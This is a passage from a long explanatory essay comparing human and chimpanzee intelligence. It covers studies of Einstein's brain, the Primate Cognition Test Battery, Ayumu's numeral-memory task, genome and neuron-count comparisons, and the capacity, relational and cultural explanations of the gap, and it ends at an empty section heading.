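When Einstein died in 1955, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain without the family's permission and had much of it cut into 240 blocks. Harvey kept the pieces for decades and occasionally sent some to researchers, according to Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain*. In 1985 Marian Diamond reported that one region had an unusually high proportion of glial cells, which support neurons. *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity* notes that a study in the 1990s found neurons packed more densely in part of the cortex, though the whole brain weighed less than the average man's. In 1999 Sandra Witelson reported that a region linked to spatial and mathematical thinking was 15 percent wider than in other brains.

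Hines (2014), in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain*, reviewed these studies and found no support for the idea that the structure of Einstein's brain reflects his abilities. Neuroskeptic (2014), in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?*, quotes the objection to Diamond's study. Her team examined seven measures in four regions, which makes 28 comparisons, and only one came out significant at the usual 5 percent level. By that standard a comparison of two identical groups still has a 5 percent chance of looking like a discovery. With 28 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false discovery is

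1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

The seven measures overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower, but one result out of 28 is about what luck would produce.

The other studies have their own problems. The one on neuron density compared Einstein with only five people. Witelson's team knew which photographs were of Einstein's brain, as National Geographic's *The tragic story of how Einstein’s brain was stolen* points out. And any brain will look unusual in some way if researchers take enough measurements. In 2013 another team reported that Einstein's corpus callosum was thicker than average. *Assessment of the corpus callosum size in male individuals with high intelligence* gives the comparison groups as 15 older and 52 younger people. The team suggested that better communication between the halves of his brain might have contributed to his genius. Treffert and Christensen had speculated that Peek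 owed some of his talents to having no corpus callosum, because the two halves might then work as one. Either idea could be right, but they link exceptional ability to opposite features of the brain, so neither is convincing without further evidence.

Hines proposed a blind test in which experts would try to tell slides of Einstein's brain from slides of ordinary ones. Frederick Lepore, who worked on a later study of the brain's shape, concedes in Discover's *Probing Einstein's Brain for Clues to His Genius* that nobody could prove a link to genius. None of this shows that Einstein's brain was ordinary, since photographs and thin slices of dead tissue would hardly reveal thousands of slightly better settings. The brain studies therefore can't settle whether Einstein belongs next to the village idiot on the scale of intelligence or, as Hofstadter thought, far to the right.

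### Minsky on genius and common sense

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that the thinking of an Einstein or a Beethoven differed little from ordinary thought. In his view, people marvel at genius and forget how little they understand about everyday thinking. In 1961 his student James Slagle wrote a program that solved nearly all the calculus problems it was given from exams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Years later, Minsky's laboratory there was still struggling to make a robot stack children's blocks. The contrast partly reflected how people wrote programs at the time, but it also showed that what people find hard is not always hard to explain.

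If geniuses think much as other people do, why are they so rare? Minsky's answer was that some children happen on better ways to learn, which help them find still better ways. A small advantage can then grow into a large one. Someone whose skill grows by 10 percent a year will be about 17 times as skilled after 30 years, compared with about four times for someone whose skill grows by 5 percent.

The Hungarian teacher László Polgár tried to create such an advantage by training his three daughters at chess from early childhood. Two became grandmasters. Susan, the eldest, became women's world champion, and Judit, the youngest, reached eighth place in the world, though none of them won the open world title. Training clearly matters a great deal, but the sisters ended up at different levels after much the same training.

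### When a few people make most of the discoveries

The best evidence against Minsky and Yudkowsky is how unequal people's achievements are. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 chemists with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If output measured ability, a few scientists would be many times as able as their colleagues.

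A large gap in achievement does not require an equally large gap in ability, as the physicist William Shockley showed in 1957. He listed eight factors in publishing a paper, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, noticing a worthwhile result and writing it up, and assumed that they multiply. Someone who is 50 percent better at each will then produce 1.5⁸, or about 25 times, as much. Success also attracts money and good students, which widens the gap further. Whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit, even if others were close. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity when Einstein's paper appeared.

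John von Neumann's achievements are harder to attribute to luck, because he did important work in so many fields, including the foundations of mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory, the design of computers and the atomic bomb. The mathematician Herman Goldstine recalled that von Neumann could recite whole chapters of books he had read years before, so he had some of Peek's memory together with a superb grasp of abstraction. The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe said he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's pointed to a species superior to man. Yet Eugene Wigner, who knew both men well, thought that Einstein's understanding was deeper, which suggests that even people this exceptional are hard to rank in a single order.

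Yudkowsky could reply that von Neumann was still a small variation on the usual design. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that the difference was small in every sense that matters. Two high jumpers with similarly built legs might manage 2.39 and 2.41 metres, and only the second would clear a bar at 2.40. If everyone else fell just short of geniuses in the same way, we could call the difference small and the results misleading. But someone who only just cleared the bar in one field would be unlikely to clear it in four others, as von Neumann did, so he must have had plenty of room to spare.

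We have to compare humans with chimpanzees by the same measure we use to compare people with each other. It would be unfair to call Einstein's advantage small because his brain had the usual parts and call the human advantage over chimpanzees huge because chimpanzees have no physics.

The claim that people are similar in intelligence is strongest for the range of things they can learn. Einstein's colleagues at the patent office could not have produced general relativity, but like him they could learn a trade, a second language or the rules of a new game. Einstein never learned to drive, and he couldn't swim, although he loved sailing.

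## Chimpanzees and humans on the same tests

To measure humans and chimpanzees on one scale, researchers have to give both the same tests, and those tests can't depend on words. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) combined 16 such tasks into the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They gave it to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city.

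The team wanted to decide between two ideas. If humans have more general intelligence than other apes, the children should outscore the apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans mainly have special skills for learning from each other, so young children should outscore apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. The team chose children who had been talking for about a year but were well below school age.

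In most tasks a human tester sat behind a table and hid a reward, and the subject chose a hiding place by poking a finger through a hole in a window. The battery took each subject three to five hours, spread over several days. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
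| Object permanence | Follow a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow it through a turn | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow it as places change | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Pick the larger amount after more is added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Find a reward by its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Find it by the change it makes in how something looks | 83 | 68 | 64 |
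| Tool use | Fetch a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose a tool that works | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's hint about where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Show a person where it is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture in a way the person will notice | 59 | 34 | 26 |
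| Gaze following | Look where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent on the ten tasks covering space, quantities and causality. On the six social tasks, the children averaged 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues took these results as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

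### Two tasks that move the averages

The tie on causality depends on a single trial. Chimpanzees were far better at fetching a reward with a stick, which each subject tried only once, and children were better at the other three causal tasks. Without the stick task, the children lead by 80 percent to 63. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) recommends leaving such tasks out of measures of general ability, because apes that have practised with sticks use them automatically.

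The social average also depends heavily on one task, social learning, which had three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. If we drop both tasks, the children lead by about 5 points on the physical tasks and 20 on the social ones. The pattern the team predicted remains, but it is much weaker.

Lucky guesses also hide part of the children's lead on physical tasks. In the noise task the subject chose between two cups, so someone who knew the answer on some trials and guessed on the rest would score

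score = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ 2

By this formula, the children, who scored 85 percent, knew the answer 70 percent of the time, and the chimpanzees, who scored 61 percent, knew it 22 percent of the time. The physical and social scores are hard to compare because guessing was possible in 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues considered that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

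The battery may also not be sensitive enough to detect some real differences. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have since given all or part of it to ten other primate species, including three kinds of lemur, and to four kinds of parrot. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that monkeys did about as well as apes. Either monkeys are as clever as apes in these respects, or the battery misses what makes apes cleverer. If the battery does miss it, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence than it seems that their abilities are equal.

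### Are the tests fair to apes?

The children grew up at home with people who talked and played with them, and a parent sat with them during the tests. The apes grew up in sanctuaries and knew humans well, but their keepers did not raise them as family. Critics such as the psychologists David Leavens and Kim Bard argue that a difference in upbringing can therefore look like a difference between species.

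Some evidence supports them. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to a few apes, some of them bonobos, that people had raised with constant conversation and symbols for communicating. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially at communication, and scored close to the German children. So an ape's score on following a human hint depends partly on its experience with humans. Dogs provide similar evidence. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet few people would conclude that dogs understand minds better in general.

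The testers were human too, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks got similar results when another ape took the human's part. They also measured how readily each subject approached new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. These are good answers, but their third, that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, is weaker. If every ape found it equally hard to take hints from another species, that would lower all their scores but not affect the correlations between apes, just as an ability that everyone shares does not affect g.

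The chimpanzees had the advantage of age. They were between 3 and 21 years old, with an average of 10, so the study shows that a toddler can match a much older ape on many physical tasks. Victoria Wobber and colleagues later compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos in the same age range. At two, the children did better than the apes only on the social tasks. By four, they also did better on the physical tasks, while the apes had hardly improved.

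After all these corrections, the best-supported difference between the two species is in how they develop. Some apes with an unusually human upbringing score about as well as toddlers, but no ape, however it was raised, has yet matched an ordinary five-year-old across the same range of tasks. It is much less certain exactly how apes differ from children aged two and a half, because that depends on how the apes grew up and which tasks are counted.

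### How chimpanzees differ from each other

Herrmann's team also looked at how individuals varied within each species. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010) used 15 of the 16 tasks, leaving out the one with the stick. In both species, individuals who did well at one spatial task tended to do well at others. The remaining tasks formed a single cluster in chimpanzees but two in children, one physical and one social. Neither species showed a single general factor.

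Burkart and colleagues consider this inconclusive, partly because scores on some tasks hardly varied. The clearest example is the social learning task, which almost every chimpanzee failed and most children passed. As with Jensen's hurdles, the variance is small when most of a group get the same result. On one trial it is about 0.09 among the chimpanzees and 0.12 among the children. With both groups combined, it rises to 0.25, and more than half of that comes from the difference between the species. The task is therefore a poor one for ranking chimpanzees against each other, even though it separates them from children better than any other task.

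A different group did find a general factor. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 captive chimpanzees, and got similar results when they retested 86 of them two years later. Hopkins told The Conversation that chimpanzees, like humans, appear to have an underlying g. The team estimated that g was about 53 percent heritable.

Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* pointed out that headlines about genes and ape intelligence exaggerated this finding. If the factor accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test scores, and genes account for half of the variation in the factor, then genes acting through the factor account for only about an eighth of the variation in scores.

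Whether g appears can depend on how researchers analyze the data. They often "rotate" factors, dividing up what the tests have in common so that each factor depends strongly on a few tests and weakly on the others. This makes the factors easier to interpret but tends to break up a general one. According to Burkart and colleagues, Hopkins's rotated results seemed to show no g, but the unrotated results from the same chimpanzees showed one.

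More recent work suggests that the differences between individual apes are real. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) tested 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans on six tasks, ten times over a year and a half. Stable individual characteristics predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group membership. But according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, the team, which included Manuel Bohn, found that the structure of ape cognition remains poorly understood.

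### A factor within a species and a factor between species

Even if chimpanzees have a g, that would not by itself show that humans and chimpanzees lie on one scale, with humans much further along it. If they did, a century of IQ research would apply to the gap between them. Whatever raises g in people, such as certain genes or a better working memory, would be a good candidate for what made our ancestors more intelligent than other apes.

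That conclusion holds only if the factor that separates individuals also separates species. Burkart and colleagues call the factor between individuals g and the factor between species G. To find G, researchers treat each species as one data point and check whether species that do well at one thing also do well at others. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory problem and 24 groups of primates, and found a G that correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. Another used reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and deception in 62 species, and a single factor explained 65 percent of the variance. Great apes scored highest in the laboratory data, and in both analyses species with larger brains had a higher G.

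But G can exist without g. Three species might average 2, 5 and 8 on each of two puzzles, so that the correlation across species is perfect. Within each species, individual scores might vary by a point or so in each direction, with no correlation between the two puzzles. This could happen if the third species had evolved two separate skills that the others lack. Burkart and colleagues call this cumulative modularity. There can also be a strong g within each species when the species have no consistent ranking across tests.

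Burkart and colleagues propose testing g and G separately against other measures. In humans and mice, g correlates with working memory and the ability to ignore distractions. Across primate species, self-control explains about two-thirds of the variation in G (adjusted r² = 0.66). They think general intelligence is the best explanation for both, but they admit that hardly anyone has run these tests on g within primate species. Studies that analyse individuals and species together have mostly found neither factor.

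In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so we cannot infer from it how minds work or evolved. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) also have doubts about ranking species by cognitive ability.

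Herrmann's data allow a rough check of the idea that children simply have more g than chimpanzees. If g were the only difference between the two groups, the factor model would imply that

children's lead on a test = the test's loading × children's lead in g

The children were 76 points ahead of the chimpanzees on social learning, but 13 behind on transposition and 51 behind on the stick task. A single difference in g could not produce that pattern. Loadings on g are normally positive, so if the children differed only in having higher g, they should lead on every task, and by more on tasks with higher loadings. Luck and practice might explain some of the children's deficits, but probably not the one of 51 points.

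Adult humans would presumably beat adult chimpanzees at nearly everything in the battery, so knowing which species did better on each task would no longer help. Researchers would have to check whether the human lead was larger on tasks with higher loadings, and they would need tasks hard enough for adult humans but possible for chimpanzees. The studies of G that Burkart and colleagues review did not include humans. Hopkins's battery left out social learning and intentions, the two tasks on which the children had the largest leads. So there is decent evidence that chimpanzees vary in something like g, but not that humans have more of the same thing. Until someone shows that, what IQ researchers learn about differences between people may not apply to the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

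### Ayumu

At least one chimpanzee has seemed to beat humans at a test of memory. The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa and his colleagues taught the Arabic numerals to Ai, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. Her son Ayumu, born in 2000, learned them too.

In the famous version of the test, five different numerals between 1 and 9 appear at random places on a touch screen. After a fraction of a second, white squares cover them, and the player has to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Sana Inoue and Matsuzawa published the results in 2007. *Primate memory showdown*, in Science News Explores, reports that university students and Ayumu both got about 80 percent right when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, barely long enough for one eye movement, the students fell to about 40 percent while Ayumu stayed near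 80.

In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa describes a trial in which a noise outside distracted Ayumu just as the numerals vanished. Ten seconds later, Ayumu turned back to the screen and touched the squares in the right order.

However, Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice on the same task, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students clearly outperformed him after practising. Four people are a small sample, but even one would be enough to show that human memory can match Ayumu's on this task.

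With more numerals the result is less clear. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the game online and recorded about 16,500 attempts by some 170 players. Among players who got more than three-quarters of their five-numeral trials right, they found 66 who came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds or less. That number is probably too high. Half the players made no more than 24 attempts, so some of the 66 may have been lucky. The numerals also always ran from 1 upwards without gaps, which made the game easier than Ayumu's.

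With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18 percent right. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight numerals at that speed, and they conclude that humans are still behind. Matsuzawa maintains that no human, however well practised, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, but he is referring to a slightly different task, in which the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. Ayumu may have a real advantage with long sequences, but few people have practised either game for as long as he did, and nobody has shown the advantage under equal conditions.

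Matsuzawa suspects that humans are worse at this task because they think about what symbols mean. Roberts and Quillinan tested this idea by replacing the numerals with unfamiliar shapes, arrows and shades of colour. Players did worse with these, which counts against the idea, although players were also less used to them than to numerals.

Even if Ayumu's advantage is real, it may be his alone. Ai did about as well as the students, and Matsuzawa's other young chimpanzees beat their mothers, though their results are less well known. Other tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it) give mixed results. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, like a child of four or five. It compares this with the traditional figure of seven for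 adult humans, but some psychologists put the human limit at about four. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

For comparing the species, how the players learned the game matters more than who won. Ayumu needed long training in the order of the numerals before he could play. The students needed only a short explanation, and they matched him at once when the numerals were displayed for the longest time. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a summary of the Kyoto work, also reports that chimpanzees did worse than humans on several other tasks, including imitation and matching perceptions across different senses.

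### Changing their minds, and pretending

Herrmann's battery tests whether an ape can use one clue at a time. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), by Hanna Schleihauf, Emily Sanford and colleagues, examines what chimpanzees do when clues conflict. The researchers worked at the sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, where Herrmann's team had also run tests.

In one experiment, chimpanzees got a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. They then got a clue for the other box and could choose again. Some clues were stronger than others, since seeing food in a box is better evidence than hearing something rattle in it. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger and to stay when it was weaker.

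An animal might do this by following the latest or most vivid clue, so the researchers ran more experiments. In one, the chimpanzees discovered that an earlier clue was misleading, for example because a stone had made the rattling noise, and then gave that clue less weight. This is good evidence that they kept track of which box they had chosen and why. Philosophers have often treated that ability as a mark of human reason. The experiments shorten the list of things that only people can do, but they included no humans, so they don't measure how much chimpanzees and humans still differ.

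The results on pretending come from a bonobo, Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with people by pointing to symbols. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye described the tests in *Science* in February 2026. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them and asked where the juice was. Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1 percent of the time. Given a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he probably hadn't just mistaken the pretend juice for real juice.

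Chimpanzees might not do the same. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that bonobos were better at tasks about what others think, and chimpanzees were better at tasks with tools. Kanzi was also unusual among bonobos because he had spent his life with people who talked to him. Two-year-old children play along with an imaginary tea party after far less preparation, and they soon start inventing their own.

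## Whether brains or culture explain the gap

Two-year-olds may join a pretend tea party more easily than Kanzi did because they have bigger brains, because they have a kind of thought that bonobos lack, or because they are better at learning from the people around them. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a theory of the whole human–chimpanzee gap. None has won, and Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the subject poorly understood. The theories do make different predictions:

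| Explanation | What changed in our ancestors | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity | Their brains could store and process more | Apes manage simple versions of human skills and fail as the load grows |
| Relational thought | They could compare one relation with another | Apes fail when appearances don't help, however light the load |
| Culture | They learned more from each other | Apes lag most at copying, and people do badly without inherited know-how |

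### The 1 percent figure

Humans and chimpanzees share about 99 percent of their DNA in the stretches that line up. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports that 1.23 percent of single letters, or about 35 million, differed between a draft chimpanzee genome and the human genome. Some of these letters also vary within one of the species, so the consistent differences between the two come to 1.06 percent or less.

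This count leaves out DNA that one species has and the other lacks. *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* added about 90 million letters of insertions and deletions, which raised the difference to about 4 percent. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, then read the repetitive regions that earlier projects had mostly skipped. Depending on which apes they compared, between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of a genome did not match the other one-to-one. For humans and chimpanzees the figure is about 15 percent, according to Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*

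The 15 percent figure includes DNA that has no counterpart in the other genome, like a chapter printed twice in only one edition of a novel, so it doesn't mean that 15 percent of the letters have changed. Yoo and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. By the same method, two chimpanzees can differ by up to 9 percent. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) accuses creationists of misleading the public with the 15 percent figure. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) points out that both methods produce the same family tree.

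Neither percentage measures a mental difference. Most of the genetic differences lie outside the genes that code for proteins, but a small change in DNA that switches genes on and off can have a large effect. Yoo and colleagues mention several genes found only in humans that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. In 2020 a German and Japanese team put one human-specific gene, *ARHGAP11B*, into marmoset fetuses. The cortex, normally smooth in marmosets, grew larger and began to fold. A few genetic changes could therefore have made the human brain much larger, but the team ended the pregnancies before birth, so we don't know whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent.

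### Twice as many neurons

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's 1,300 to 1,400. Weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as ours. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and *The elephant brain in numbers* reports only 5.6 billion in the cortex, the outer layer that humans rely on for language and planning. The same paper gives about 8 billion for the chimpanzee's cortex, while other estimates are between 6 and 7 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports about 16 billion for humans. Our brains are more than three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's but have only about twice as many cortical neurons.

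In other respects the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain of its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that it follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only in its total number of neurons. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike, although many people think it grew out of proportion in humans. That share would be about 1.3 billion neurons in a human and 0.6 billion in a chimpanzee.

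In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a genetic increase in information capacity is enough to explain language, mathematics, tool use and other human abilities. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store, and pass between its parts, in a given time. They reject theories that credit a single special ability.

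Their best evidence comes from tasks so simple that they should require no special ability. In one, the player has to pick the odd one out of three objects to get a reward. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy, and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, while humans could keep track of twelve.

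Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. A learner who can hold only three items at once might see AB and then ABA, but would never see that AB repeats in ABAB. A learner who can hold four items can see the repetition and predict the rest of the sequence, however long it gets. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. A child and a bonobo with similar language training from the age of three months both understood that "put some water in the coke" differs from "put some coke in the water". The bonobo had trouble with requests such as "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which are simple but contain more things to remember.

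They back this up with a theorem about computers. If a computer's working memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. It can check that a string goes ABABAB, for example, but not that a run of As is followed by equally many Bs. If the memory grows slightly faster, the computer can recognise patterns from a higher class. But the theorem concerns memory that expands to fit the input, which no brain's memory does, so strictly speaking it puts humans and chimpanzees in the same class.

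The theory has other difficulties. Some chimpanzees can remember four or more boxes they have already searched, so a limit of three items can't be the whole explanation. The children in the odd-one-out task had spent years working out what adults wanted from them in games, so culture may partly explain why they learned quickly.

Some people may have fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee. In one study, people's counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, compared with an estimated 8 billion for chimpanzees. Part of that spread may come from the counting method, since averages in three such studies varied from 10 to 21 billion. But surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, which leaves roughly as many working cortical neurons as a chimpanzee has. Although many of these children have lasting difficulties, many also talk in full sentences and some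 learn to read, and no chimpanzee does either. So the organisation or development of neurons must matter as well as their number.

The figures above don't support describing human neurons as denser rather than simply more numerous, which Cantlon and Piantadosi tend to do. Humans have 16 billion cortical neurons in a 1,350-gram brain, or about 12 million per gram, and chimpanzees have 8 billion in a 400-gram brain, or 20 million per gram.

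They say their argument is only about differences between species, which may have different causes from differences within a species. Although their theory might seem to imply it, they don't claim that humans are simply further than chimpanzees along g, the scale on which people differ from each other.

### Relations between relations

Darwin wrote that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. In their view, other animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another, but only humans reason systematically about relations independently of what the related things look like.

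A matching task illustrates the idea. An animal sees two identical shapes, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. BB is correct, but it shares no shape with AA, so the animal has to see that the relation within each pair is the same. Pigeons and baboons can do something similar with pictures of sixteen icons, but they do much worse with only a few. This suggests that they respond to how varied the picture looks rather than to sameness. The result is also hard to explain with the capacity theory, since two icons should be easier to remember than sixteen.

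Chimpanzees can pass the two-item version if they have first learned to use one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". Similarly, children under four tend to succeed at such tasks only if an adult gives them a word for the relation. Penn and colleagues argue that once an animal associates every identical pair with the same token, it can match token to token and no longer has to compare relations. That may be true, but children might be doing much the same with words, in which case the human advantage would be having so many words.

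In reply to Penn and colleagues, Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is central to human intelligence, but think it forms a feedback loop with language, in which each improves the other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the difference might come from learned, external symbol systems. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks Penn and colleagues may have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly. Later work partly supports this. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite experiments in which crows passed relational matching tasks with shapes, colours and sizes.

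The claim that no other animal can compare relations at all now looks doubtful. It is still true that no other animal uses such comparisons across as many subjects as a schoolchild does, but we would also expect this if the capacity theory were right.

### Explorers who starved

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the 2007 test battery, thinks humans are special mainly in how they share attention and goals, and so in how they learn from each other. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, adding some useless taps with a stick. When the box was transparent and the taps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees left them out, but the children still copied them.

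The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that faithful copying like the children's, though it looks foolish, is a large part of why humans do so well. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he argues that people survive on know-how that no one could have worked out alone. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that humans share a "cultural brain", which pools information across communities and generations. Some of his most vivid evidence comes from European explorers who died in places where other people had lived for centuries.

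In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for a sea route north of Canada. The ships had steam engines, libraries and about three years of food, but they became trapped in the ice near King William Island. In April 1848 the 105 men still alive abandoned the ships, and they all died. The Netsilik Inuit lived in the same region by hunting seals at breathing holes in the ice, burning the blubber in stone lamps, building snow houses and sewing clothes from caribou skin. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived at the island with six men and learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel. All seven men survived the two winters they spent there.

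Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. The Yandruwandha, who lived along Cooper Creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate large amounts of it, but they kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that seem to reduce the danger, such as mixing the flour with plenty of water. Burke and Wills apparently left out steps whose purpose was hard to guess. Both men died, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a search party found him more than two months later.

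Factors other than knowledge may also have affected the outcomes in these cases. Many of Franklin's men were probably ill before they left the ships, and the Netsilik lived in small, scattered bands, so the island might not have fed 105 extra people no matter how much they knew. Still, the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, and it is hard to explain why they fared differently without appealing to differences in knowledge.

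These cases, however, explain a difference between groups of humans. As with height in the Netherlands, the cause of a difference within a species need not be the cause of a difference between species. Amundsen and King did well because they could learn from their hosts, whereas a chimpanzee could have spent ten winters with the Netsilik without learning to sew a coat.

### How know-how accumulates

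Cumulative culture is know-how that builds up over generations until it exceeds what anyone could invent in a lifetime. Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, because each generation has to hold on to what the last one achieved before it can add more. Simple arithmetic shows why faithful copying matters so much. Suppose each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share of those it already had. The total stops growing when losses equal inventions:

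number of techniques = inventions per generation ÷ (1 − share passed on)

If half the techniques survive each generation, the total levels off at 2. It levels off at 10 if 90 percent survive and at 100 if 99 percent survive.

People also get ideas for new techniques from old ones, as they did for the fire drill from the bow, or the other way round. If every hundred techniques lead to two more per generation, a group that passes on 90 percent has 92 for every hundred it had before, and its total levels off at 12.5. A group that passes on 99 percent has 101 for every hundred, and its total grows without limit. In this simplified model, a modest difference in copying determines whether a species stays at about a dozen techniques or accumulates enough to eventually build aircraft.

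Know-how can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills.

Henrich thinks that culture also changed our genes. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits how many neurons other apes can have. Cooking makes more of the energy in food available. People who knew how to cook could support larger brains, which let them learn more techniques, and the more there was to learn, the more useful a large brain became. But cooking may have started too late to explain the early growth. Clear signs of fire use go back about a million years, and our ancestors' brains had been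 growing for perhaps a million years before that. Cutting and pounding food with stone tools also makes it easier to digest, and those tools are old enough to have contributed.

If this is right, brains and culture are not really competing explanations. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that an increasingly demanding culture may be why human brains changed, but they object that cultural theories don't explain what changed. They add that learning from others may take more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace.

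### Copying in chimpanzees and bees

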